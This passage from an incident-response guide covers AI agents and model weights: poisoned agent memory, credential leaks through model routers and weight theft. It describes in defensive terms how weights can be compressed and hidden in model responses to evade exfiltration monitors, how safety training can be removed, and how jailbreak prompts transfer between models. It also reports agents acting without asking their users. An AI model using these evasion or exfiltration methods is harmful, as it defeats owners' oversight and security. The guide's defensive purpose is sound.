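One person could read all the notes in just over five hours, at 15 seconds each, but could easily miss a planted one. Dong and colleagues designed their attack to leave notes that look ordinary. The company should restore the backup and add back only the notes that someone needs and can confirm from another source.

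If the agent's supplier stores the memory, the customer may be able to delete it but not restore an older version. The team should then save a copy of the notes, delete them all from the memory, and re-enter the important ones by hand.

### Decoy credentials sent through model routers

Even if nobody pastes a credential into a prompt, an agent can put one there by reading a settings file or running a command that prints a password. That text then becomes part of the conversation, which many agents resend in full with every request to the model. In such an agent, a key that appears at step 5 of a 40-step task would be in the next 35 prompts.

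Those prompts may pass through companies the user has never heard of. A model router, such as OpenRouter, gives developers a single connection to many models and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, led a test of where such prompts go. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that his team sent nearly two million prompts with decoy secrets between July and November 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a web link, a fake login and a real key to an empty Amazon account, none of which existed anywhere else. Any use of one meant somebody had read that prompt.

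The decoys revealed that three companies that host models had been compromised, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the worst case, attackers took about 200 Amazon keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours, made tens of thousands of calls with them, searched for stored files and tried to give themselves more access. Dragos also found resellers that could view and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging. One planted link appeared in an internal company chat in China.

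The thefts happened at particular hosts during particular periods, and almost every prompt sent to those hosts at those times might have been copied. The overall rate of 0.01%, or about 200 keys from two million prompts, is therefore not the chance that a given prompt leaked. The count of three is a minimum, because the test can't detect a thief who reads a decoy but never uses it.

OpenRouter said nobody had broken into its own systems. It removed three hosts and notified customers who might be affected. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Whichever is right, all three companies have disclosed incidents:

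| Company | What happened | Prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent exposed a GitHub credential, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | June and July, three models |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that processed requests for a DeepSeek model | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax, the model's developer | 28 May to 11 November |

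Some of the exposed prompts carried a "Zero Data Retention" request, a request that the host not store them. A host that honours the request still has to read the prompt to answer it, so an intruder on the live server can read it. OpenRouter withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 model connections until they pass new tests, in some cases only as a precaution.

A separate study from April tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that 17 of the free routers, about 4%, used decoy Amazon credentials that passed through them. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, nine of the 428 routers altered a model's replies by inserting malicious code into the model's instructions to the agent. One router started making changes only after 50 requests, so a short test would have missed them.

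The same researchers ran decoy routers and observed 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of them (91%), the agent acted without asking the user. Someone who let an agent act this way through an untrustworthy router should assume that an intruder may have run commands on the machine, and look for footholds as well as exposed credentials.

Network Security Magazine advises rotating any secrets sent through third-party hosts since July. The team should search its saved prompts, agent logs and tool outputs for anything that looks like a credential, and revoke each one it finds. The search has to go back to June for Together AI and to 28 May for Novita.

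The team also has to find out how each secret got into a prompt. If the agent read it from a settings file, the agent will read the replacement from the same file and send that out too. A secret saved in the agent's memory can also return in later prompts. The invented company's agent can read an old email that contains a credential, so the company should revoke the credential and delete the email before reconnecting the mailbox.

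## When model weights may have been copied

Stolen model weights cannot be revoked the way a credential can. Patching the server, replacing every credential and deleting the original file have no effect on the copy. The thief has the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation through stolen keys would produce.

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked". It cited Meta's LLaMA, which spread online in March 2023, and a Mistral model that appeared in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in. Meta had been sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

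### If the thief took only an encrypted copy

The exception is an encrypted copy taken without its key. The thief can't use the copy unless they get the key, so the owner can still protect the weights by securing or destroying it.

This exception applies less often than a company might assume from its records. Cloud stores usually encrypt files on disk but decrypt them for any role that has permission to read them. An intruder who used the invented company's gateway role would have received a readable file, even though the store lists it as encrypted. The exception is more likely to apply if the intruder copied a raw disk image or a file that the company had encrypted before uploading.

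The owner should work in this order:

1. Search the key service's log for decryption requests during the intrusion.
2. Stop every compromised account and role from using the key.
3. Encrypt the company's own copies with a new key.
4. Disable the old key, and destroy it once nothing the company needs depends on it.

An intruder who copied the encrypted weights file may still be able to open it after ordinary key rotation. Many systems encrypt the file with one key and encrypt that key with a master key. Rotating the master key leaves the file's key unchanged, so an intruder who read the file's key from a server's memory can still use it. If the intruder controlled an inference server, the owner should assume the encryption gave no protection, because the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

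### Checking whether the files left

The investigation starts with the permissions in force during the intrusion, which may differ from today's. The team should list every account and role that could read the weights, and every place that held a copy, such as the model store, the inference server's disk, backups and container images.

The store's access log is usually the best evidence, if it was switched on at the time. Amazon's storage service doesn't record reads of individual files by default. A program can download a large file in thousands of pieces, so investigators should add up the bytes sent to each account or role instead of looking for a single 140 GB read. They should also compare the reads with server restarts, because an inference server normally reads the whole file when it starts. If the log shows five complete reads in a week with three restarts, two of the reads need another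 explanation.

Records of outbound traffic can help rule out a transfer through the company's own network, but they can't rule out a copy made inside the cloud. An intruder with the right permissions can copy the weights directly to their own cloud account, or share a disk snapshot with that account, without the data crossing the company's network. Investigators have to look for those actions in the cloud provider's audit logs.

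### How long the transfer takes

For a file of *S* bytes and a connection of *R* bits per second, the transfer time is:

$$t = \frac{8S}{R}$$

| What the thief takes | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits | At 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 140 GB model | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 13 days |
| The same model at 4 bits per parameter, 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 3 days |
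| The same model at about 1.15 bits, 10 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| An adapter of 0.5 GB | 4 seconds | 7 minutes | 67 minutes |

The intruder in the example had access for 23 days and could have copied the full 140 GB at about 6 GB a day, or less than 0.6 megabits a second. An alert for sudden large transfers would probably have missed a transfer that slow.

The last row matters to any company that started from a public model and trained only an adapter. A thief can download the public model legally and needs to steal only the adapter, which is small enough to go unnoticed in normal network traffic.

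A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Compression to 4 bits per parameter is common and reduces quality only slightly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much further a thief could compress them. Companies compress models to run them efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

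The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

The result was much worse for a model with 7 billion parameters, whose score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. The researchers used only 50 million tokens to repair that model, so more training might have recovered some of the loss. They also suggested that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, but they based this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and didn't fully test whether such a model still answered questions well.

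Investigators should therefore compare unexplained traffic with the sizes of several possible copies. Suppose the invented company finds 12 GB of unexplained outbound data. That is too little for the full model or a 4-bit copy, but enough for the 10 GB version. The company could reasonably conclude that nobody took a good copy by that route, though it couldn't rule out a damaged one.

A partial copy is normally far less useful, because a model needs all its layers to work. But an intruder who still has access can return for the rest, so an interrupted download is a reason to remove them quickly. Brown and colleagues also tested a defence that regularly rearranges the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. They found that an attacker could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, but that recovering a whole model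 this way was much harder.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If a server can send out nothing but model responses, an intruder who controls it could hide the weights in those responses. This is called steganography. Brown and colleagues estimate how long it would take:

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

*M* is the model's size in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each user receives a day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each response that can carry hidden data. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and a thief who has 200,000 fake accounts and can hide data in a tenth of each response.

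If users receive only text, the thief needs 6,000 days to steal the full model, or 188 days if it is compressed 32-fold. If each user receives one image per day, those times fall to 118 days and less than 4 days. In the text-only case, if the owner has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. These figures are best used to compare scenarios, because nobody has measured that detection rate and 32-fold compression noticeably damaged the small test model.

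*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's responses on a separate trusted server. The server repeats the model's calculation with the same random seed and checks whether the model would plausibly have chosen each word. A thief who hides data in the responses has to choose some less likely words. On one 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with false alarms below 1%. Copying out a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. (The paper gives the traffic as 1,000 gigabits a day, but these times are only correct for gigabytes.) The check covers only the model's responses, so a thief could still copy the weights by another route.

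### What a holder can do with the weights

Someone with the weights can use the model without the owner's logs, spending limits or content filters. According to RAND, they also need only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. In 2024 RAND estimated the computing cost of running a frontier model at less than $5 per million tokens. A settings file in the same folder as the weights often describes the architecture. The invented company's model fits on two graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, or on one if the weights are compressed to 4 bits each.

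Someone who copies a model's weights does not get the filters that run as separate programs. The copied model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but the holder can remove this by training the model further. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) removed it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Knowledge that the model never learned is harder for a holder of the weights to add. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on that subject, although they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. The owner has to filter the data before training the model, so this precaution can't be added after a theft.

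A holder can also search the copy for prompts that defeat the deployed version's safeguards, with as many attempts as they like and without the owner seeing any. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for such prompts on open models and tried them on commercial ones. At least one of several prompts worked in 87% of tests on GPT-3.5 and 2% of tests on Claude 2. Those models are old, and later safeguards may block the same prompts. But the researchers relied on different models sharing a weakness, while a thief could search the same model that the owner is running.

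Finally, the holder can try to recover text that the model memorised in training. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but that the largest models tested had not memorised most books. Famous novels appear many times in training data, so the result doesn't show how much of a support ticket a model would memorise if the ticket appeared there only once.

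A company that trained its model on internal documents can test how much of them it memorized by giving it the openings of sampled records and counting how many it completes correctly. If the training data contained passwords or API keys, the company should revoke them whatever the test shows, because someone with a copy of the weights can keep trying to extract them for longer than the company will.

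### Marking weights so that a copy can be traced

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies the owner. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message across the weights of one layer in a copy of a model. The message recorded when and where the copy was made, and adding it took 0.1 seconds. They then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens and could still read the whole message.

If the copy of the weights on each server has a different watermark, the owner of a leaked file can work out which server it came from and roughly when. That could settle whether the theft happened during a known intrusion or through a partner. Mistral's chief executive described the copy of its model that leaked in 2024 as watermarked.

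Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately. Their test also used 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than the 1 billion they used to repair the compressed model, so it doesn't show that the mark would survive heavy compression and retraining. The owner must have added the mark before the theft and needs the suspect weights to read it, so the owner can't check a model that the thief offers only as an online service.

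A behavioural fingerprint avoids that last problem. The owner trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then asks suspect services that question. A thief who retrains the model may erase the answer, and a filter could block it.

An owner who did neither can still compare a suspect file's weights with the original, since light retraining changes most weights only slightly. A close match is strong evidence that one model came from the other, but the owner can't tell from it which of several identical copies leaked.

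### Notices, replacement and warnings

A legal notice can get a public copy of the weights taken down if the company hosting it cooperates. In March 2023 Meta used a copyright notice to have GitHub take down a tool for downloading LLaMA, but people were already sharing the files directly with one another. A notice doesn't remove private copies, and sending one can confirm that a leaked file is genuine. Before asking for a file's removal, the owner should save a copy for comparison and ask the host to preserve its upload records.

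Replacing the deployed model can protect the service, because attacks prepared on the stolen version may fail on the new one. Light retraining may not be enough, since the attacks that Zou and colleagues found worked across models from different developers. Changing the filters and any private text added before each prompt is easier, and the owner can do it the same day. RAND recommends using such text because an outsider doesn't know it and so can't reproduce the deployed system exactly. Full replacement is most worthwhile if the model is a security control, such as a fraud detector, because a thief can test transactions against the copy until one passes.

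The owner should warn three groups:

- Customers whose data the model may have memorised can replace any exposed secrets.
- Partners with licensed copies can check their own systems, in case the leak came from one of them.
- Hosting platforms can look for the files if the owner gives them the hashes, but a converted or compressed copy will have different ones.

Each warning should make clear whether the theft is confirmed or only possible. The recipients can't recall the weights, and a vague warning gives them little to act on.

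The owner can also monitor the deployed service more closely. New accounts whose attacks succeed on the first attempt are suspicious, because most attackers fail repeatedly before they succeed. Monitoring may reveal someone who uses the copy to attack the service, but not someone who only runs the copy on their own hardware.

### RAND's levels and what developers have promised

All these responses are weak compared with preventing the theft, which is what RAND's report is about. RAND left the question of limiting harm after a theft outside its scope. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop:

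| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where possible, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, keys in a key-management system, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people |
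| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits enforced by hardware, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation of the storage |

RAND based the levels on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, so they reflect informed judgment rather than testing. It judged that off-the-shelf products could not, at the time, bring an internet-connected system to SL5. According to the newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is working to turn SL5 into a standard companies can adopt.

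In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's levels to the methods developers use to build models. They note that someone with the weights can sometimes work out some of those methods, so a theft may also help a competitor train its next model.

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and "preliminary" limits on outbound traffic. The controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so they aren't a promise to stop an intelligence agency. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the traffic limits so low that a thief who has broken in would probably be caught before copying all the weights.

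Developers rarely say which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading laboratories have nearly completed SL2 and are moving to SL3, and that perhaps a few are starting on SL4.

A hard limit on outbound data also helps investigators. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. The paper adds that text compresses much better than weights, so a company that compresses its responses can set a lower limit without cutting off customers.

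Suppose the invented company's inference servers could send out only 2 GB a day. At most 46 GB could have left over 23 days, which rules out the full 140 GB file but not a 4-bit copy. If the company could lower the limit to 0.5 GB a day by compressing responses, at most 11.5 GB could have left, which would also rule out a 4-bit copy. The limit has to cover every route out, including copies made inside the cloud.

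### Known thefts and the duty to report them

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks remain among the clearest public cases of copied weights. The large intrusions of 2026 mostly exposed other data. For example, ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes the Hugging Face breach as exposing internal datasets and user credentials. A lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, because a thief has no reason to publish a useful copy and the victim may never notice the theft.

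The law also doesn't always require a victim to report a theft. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters expected the chapter to affect only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter's security commitment also exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download.

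act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, gives a deadline of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. A company that doesn't yet have all the facts still has to send an initial report and record what is missing.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under that definition, a developer whose weights were stolen would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. It would then have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state also keeps individual reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised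 summaries, starting in 2027.

The invented company probably falls under neither rule. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If the company trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is below both thresholds. Customer contracts and data-protection law can set separate deadlines, so the company should still check them, particularly if the model may have memorised personal data.

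## Checking that access has ended and closing the incident

An incident is ready to close when tests show that the intruder can no longer get in and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk has done so in writing. Infosecurity Magazine's criterion for closing an incident, that the stolen credentials no longer work, is necessary but not enough, because a foothold or a note planted in an agent's memory can remain after every credential has stopped working.

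### What NIST and CISA ask for

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guide to incident response, published as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. It tells organisations to declare the end of recovery "based on criteria", but leaves the criteria to them. It explains that technical methods now change too often for one fixed document to cover. When NIST published the previous version in 2012, a response was usually over in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

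CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* lists steps for federal agencies in a fixed order, including disconnecting the whole network from the internet for three to five days. Agencies then verify each step, keep any machine they haven't fully fixed off the network, and give a written assessment of the remaining risk to senior leaders, who decide whether to reconnect.

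CISA wrote these steps to remove a patient, state-backed intruder, and most owners of a compromised AI gateway won't need to go offline for five days. But any company can verify each step and write down the remaining risk.

The timetable that Infosecurity Magazine published in November 2026 covers the two weeks after attackers start exploiting a flaw on a large scale, then a longer period of monitoring. It is one author's judgement and includes no measurements to support the dates.

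| | CISA's eviction guidance (2021) | NIST's guide (2025) | Infosecurity Magazine (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Official, and binding on some federal agencies | Official, but voluntary outside government | One author's opinion |
| When the work is finished | Staff have verified every step and leaders have judged the remaining risk | The organisation's own criteria are met | The old credentials no longer work |
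| Watch afterwards | "Hours, days, and weeks", with no end date | No length given | Three to six months |

The guidance that accompanies CISA's June 2026 directive recommends a triage report. According to Inside Privacy, this report ends with recommended next steps, so it helps an agency decide whether to start a full response. It comes too early in the process to serve as a closure report.

CISA also offers a free Eviction Strategies Tool, which it hired the research organisation MITRE to build. The tool matches what responders found with countermeasures from a database. A team can use it to look for steps missing from its plan.

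### The tests for closure

Someone who didn't do the original work should run each test, because people tend to repeat their mistakes when they check their own work. In a small company, two engineers can check each other's.

| What must be true | How to test it | Who tests | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw is closed | Check the version that is actually running, on every copy | An engineer who didn't install the patch | Version output, with machine name and time |
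| Systems come from trusted sources | Compare files and images with protected references | An engineer who didn't rebuild them | Hashes, and the source of each reference |
| Every listed credential fails | Try each one at the service that accepts it | Someone who didn't revoke them | Key identifier, time and exact response |
| Old sessions have ended | Reuse a cookie saved from a test account | The administrator of another system | The response, and the session list |
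| The agent's state is clean | Compare its memory and settings with the approved versions | The agent's owner and a security engineer | Backup date and list of differences |
| Affected customers know | Compare the notices sent with the list of exposed secrets | Support or legal staff | Delivery records and replies |
| Someone has accepted the remaining uncertainty | Read the list of open questions with the system's owner | A senior manager | A signed and dated statement |

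The first test is needed even after an administrator has reported the patch as installed, because the report can be wrong. In 2025 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix two flaws in Cisco firewalls that attackers were exploiting. The Record's *Federal agencies not fully patching vulnerable Cisco devices* reports that CISA later found problems among devices that agencies had marked as "patched". TechRadar's *CISA warns exploited Cisco flaws are a serious risk, so patch now* reports that more than 32,000 devices were still vulnerable.

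Cloud systems can also bring a flaw back, because many automatically start extra servers when traffic rises, using a stored image that may predate the patch. The tester should start a new server the same way and check its version too.

For the second test, Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups before restoring from them and checking the restored systems before putting them into service. They also recommend looking for footholds on other likely targets, because a superficial search can let an incident continue on machines nobody is watching. The build pipeline is an obvious place to look. A 2026 alert in CISA's *US CERT Current Activity* advises developers to look for unauthorised changes made under the names of automated accounts, such as `build-bot`, because a reviewer could easily ignore those changes.

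The team can test an agent by running it with test accounts and recording every action it takes. But a planted instruction may take effect only when a certain phrase appears, so a normal test run is weaker evidence than a comparison of the stored files.

### Trying the old credentials safely

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Safeguard advises OpenCode users to test that revoked API keys no longer work. Other credentials need different tests, and some results are easy to misread.

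| Credential | Harmless test | Passes if | Misleading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider API key | List the available models | The provider says the key is invalid | An error caused by a rate limit or an empty balance |
| Database password | Log in from a machine the database accepts | The database rejects the password | A blocked connection, which doesn't test the password |
| SSH key | Log in to each machine that trusted it | The machine rejects that key | A successful login with another key on the tester's laptop |
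| Refresh token | Request a new access token | The login service refuses | An error caused by a wrong client secret |
| Session cookie | Open a page that requires a login | The login page appears | A copy of the page saved by the browser |
| Signing key | Sign a token for a test user and send it to every service | Every service rejects it | A rejection because the test token was badly formed |

If a refresh token still works, the test itself creates a new access token, which the team then has to revoke as well.

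The team needs the old credentials for these tests, so it should save them in the protected evidence store before replacing them. If a credential is gone, the next best evidence is the issuer's record that it was revoked. The tester should work on a clean machine and never paste a credential into a public key-checking site or a chatbot.

Testing each credential once is usually enough, and repeated attempts may lock an account that staff need. The people watching the logs should know the time and source address of the tests in advance, or they may mistake the tests for the intruder's activity. The company should test credentials it doesn't own only with the owner's permission.

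The record needs to include the issuer's identifier for the credential but not the credential itself. Nelson and colleagues advise protecting the integrity of incident records and limiting who can read them. They also suggest weighing the possibility of prosecution against the cost of storage when deciding how long to keep evidence.

Some systems accept the previous secret by design. Microsoft's Active Directory, which manages logins in many offices, has an account called krbtgt whose password protects login tickets. The system keeps the previous password active, so CISA tells agencies to reset it twice and to let the first reset finish before starting the second. A tester who tried only the new password would not notice that the old one still worked.

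### Hunting for attempts to use them

After the tests, the team watches for anyone else trying the old credentials. Infosecurity Magazine suggests doing this in the second week and looking for logins from unusual places, cloud requests from outside the company's own addresses, and common passwords being tried on many accounts. SecurityWeek's summary of CISA's response playbooks also suggests looking for signs that the attacker is reacting to containment. For example, an intruder who has just lost a key may try several others within minutes.

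CISA told the SolarWinds victims to monitor failed logins after changing the credentials for their network equipment. Some of these failures will come from forgotten programs that still use the old password rather than from a thief. The source address and timing usually help to tell the two apart. A backup job fails at the same minute every night from a known server, while a login attempt from an unfamiliar hosting company needs investigation.

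Who keeps the logs determines whether the team can see attempts to use old keys. The invented company's gateway can record every attempt to use one of its 300 old user keys. But a model provider may not show a customer any attempts with a deleted key, so a thief could try one every day without the company knowing.

The same hunt should cover accounts that should no longer exist. Infosecurity Magazine recommends comparing the account list with records of former staff and contractors. It cites a Danish case in which someone used a small company's access to the national population register to take data on 8.8 million people. An anonymous hacker told the newspaper Politiken that they had logged in with a former employee's leaked password, but nobody has confirmed this.

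### Decoy credentials as alarms

A decoy credential is one that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. Nelson and colleagues include "deception technology" in their recommendations for monitoring, but they don't explain how to set up decoy credentials. For an AI system, it could work like this:

1. Create a real key in a separate, empty cloud or provider account, with no useful permissions and no ability to spend money.
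2. Give it an ordinary name, similar to those of the keys around it.
3. Put a different decoy in each place to watch, such as the gateway's settings, the secret store, the backups and the agent's settings file.
4. Set an alert for any use of each key, and send it to someone who can respond at any hour.
5. Use each decoy once to check that the alert arrives.

Because each place has its own decoy, the alert shows where the thief found the key. An alert from the decoy in the backups, for instance, would mean that someone has read the backups since the team planted it. Such a warning could have helped Zeabur in October, when an intruder was taking new keys from its backups.

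Decoys that the team plants after the clean-up mainly test whether it missed a foothold or a stolen login, because they detect only someone who can still read the places where they are planted and who tries to use them. They can't reveal what a thief copied earlier. Some security scanners try any key they come across, which can cause false alarms, so the team should keep a private list of the decoys and check whether a colleague's scanner caused the alert.

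The team can also turn an old key into an alarm by removing all its permissions instead of deleting it. Any attempt to use the key would then reveal a thief who copied it before the clean-up, but one overlooked permission would leave the thief with real access. Deleting the old key and planting a new decoy is safer.

Using a decoy key is much less dangerous than letting an intruder into a decoy system to study them. Nelson and colleagues warn that letting the intruder in delays containment, and they advise talking to the legal department first. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) limits the practice to advanced security teams.

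### How long to keep watching

Weeks without an alert are weak evidence that nobody has the credentials. CISA (2025) warns that criminals resell stolen credentials and combine them with data from earlier breaches before using them. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a remote-access login that sits in a bundle of stolen data for weeks before a broker notices and resells it. The company may have closed the original incident a month before someone uses the login, and nobody connects that use to the incident.

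The attacker took even longer to use the LiteLLM Agent Platform key that led to the poisoned October release, doing so 136 days after the key became public. A 90-day watch would have ended 46 days too early, but a six-month watch would have covered it.

Watching has a cost, and its value falls with time. Suppose the invented company sees a 10% chance that it missed a credential that a thief will eventually use. A weekly review of the logs would catch 90% of such misuse, and catching it early would save $180,000. If the review continued indefinitely, its expected value would be:

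$$0.10 \times 0.90 \times \$180{,}000 = \$16{,}200$$

How quickly the company gets this value depends on how soon thieves act. The table compares two guesses, in which the chance that a thief is still waiting to act halves every 30 days or every 90 days.

| Month of the watch | Value if the chance halves every 30 days | Value if it halves every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,100 | $3,300 |
| 2 | $4,100 | $2,700 |
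| 3 | $2,000 | $2,100 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $1,700 |
| 5 | $500 | $1,300 |
| 6 | $300 | $1,100 |

If the review costs $1,500 a month, it is worth continuing for three months in the first case and four in the second. Both periods are within Infosecurity Magazine's range, but a company with more to lose should continue the review for longer. Automatic alerts cost much less to run, so the company should keep them after the weekly review ends. If the alerts already catch most misuse, the review is worth less than its value in the table.

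The monitoring period should start when the company finishes revoking credentials, which may be weeks after the patch. The company also has to keep its logs for the whole period, or it will be unable to trace anything it discovers late.

### What should reopen an incident

The team should agree on the triggers before closing, when nobody yet has a reason to argue that a new finding doesn't count:

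- An old credential works, no matter who discovers it.
- Someone uses a decoy, and no colleague or scanner was responsible.
- A foothold or an unexplained account turns up on a machine the team had marked as clean.
- New evidence shows that attacks began before the start of the log search, or a supplier adds another product to those affected.
- Stolen data appears for sale and contains a secret that was not on the list.

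A rejected attempt to use an old credential should not reopen the incident by itself, because it shows that the revocation worked. But it may confirm a theft that was only assumed, which can matter for insurance and legal duties to notify people.

CISA's playbooks tell responders who find new signs of compromise to return to technical analysis and reconsider how far the intruder got. The team can start with the new finding rather than repeat everything, work out what else the intruder could have reached from there, and run the closure tests on anything newly added to the list.

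### Telling customers whose secrets leaked

A company that stores its customers' keys usually can't revoke them, because other services issued them. It can only delete its own copies, warn the customers and ask the issuers for help. It should send the warning as soon as it knows which secrets were exposed, without waiting for the incident to close. One of the two stolen keys that Wiz followed was in heavy use by the fourth day.

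OpenCode emailed affected users the morning after its October breach and also notified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A model provider may be able to disable or monitor exposed keys whose owners don't read the email in time.

OpenCode told users that anyone who had not received an email was unaffected. Safeguard advised users to review their keys anyway, including those that other administrators had added to a shared workspace. Safeguard's advice was safer because a company's first list of victims is often incomplete. Vercel, for example, later found more affected customers than it had first identified.

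A useful notice should contain:

- the name and issuer of each exposed secret, but not its value
- the dates when someone could have read it, and whether the theft is confirmed or only possible
- instructions to revoke it at the issuer, not just delete it from the company's platform
- the date from which to check usage and bills
- a way to confirm that the notice is genuine, because criminals also send false breach warnings

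The notice should go to every administrator of the account, because the person who added the key may have left. Nelson and colleagues advise following the legal and contractual notification rules, which change often. But a customer whose stolen key still works needs the warning even if no law requires it.

Before closing the incident, the company can require that every notice arrived, that someone followed up on those that bounced, and that its own systems no longer hold the old secrets, but it can't require every customer to act.

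### The invented company's closure sheet

The invented company runs its tests on day 23. Besides its own 342 credentials, it has found 25 secrets belonging to 18 customers in support cases that the agent could read.

| Item | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw closed | Pass | The fixed version runs on the gateway and on a newly started copy |
| Trusted sources | Pass | Staff rebuilt the host, the build server and the gateway's image from reviewed code |
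| Credentials | **Fail** | Services rejected 341 of 342, but one API key still lists models |
| Sessions | Pass | The saved test cookie leads to the login page |
| Agent state | Pass | The memory comes from the day −8 backup, and the settings match the approved list |
| Customers | Pass | All 18 received a notice on day 18, and 13 have replied |
| Remaining uncertainty | Ready to sign | 12 GB of outbound data is unexplained, so a damaged copy of the model may have left |

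The key that still worked came from the old test server, the last system the team had added to its list. Staff had revoked a key with the same name in the company's main provider account, but the one on the test server belonged to a trial account an employee had opened two years earlier. Nobody had checked the key's identifier.

The company can't close the incident while a stolen key still works, so it revokes the key on day 24 and checks the trial account's records, which show three short requests from an unfamiliar address on day 9. The intruder had therefore probably got into the test server. The team had listed that server as reachable but had no evidence that anyone had entered it. Staff save the server's disk as evidence and shut the server down the same day. They also check whether anyone had copied new credentials to it, since any that were copied would need replacing again.

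The gateway stays in service because the failed key doesn't open it and the test server is now off. On day 25 a second engineer tries all 342 credentials again, and every service rejects them. The head of engineering accepts in writing the uncertainty about the model and closes the incident. The weekly log review will run until day 114, 90 days after the last revocation.

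## Limiting what stolen credentials can do

The last key the invented company revoked was static, meaning it worked until someone cancelled it. A credential that expires automatically shortens residual access even if nobody knows it was stolen. Other designs limit where a stolen credential works, what it gives access to and how much a thief can spend with it.

### How a program gets a temporary token

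Workload identity replaces a stored key with proof of which program is asking. The company needs an identity provider, a service that issues signed statements about its programs, and most cloud platforms include one. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how this works for its Claude models:

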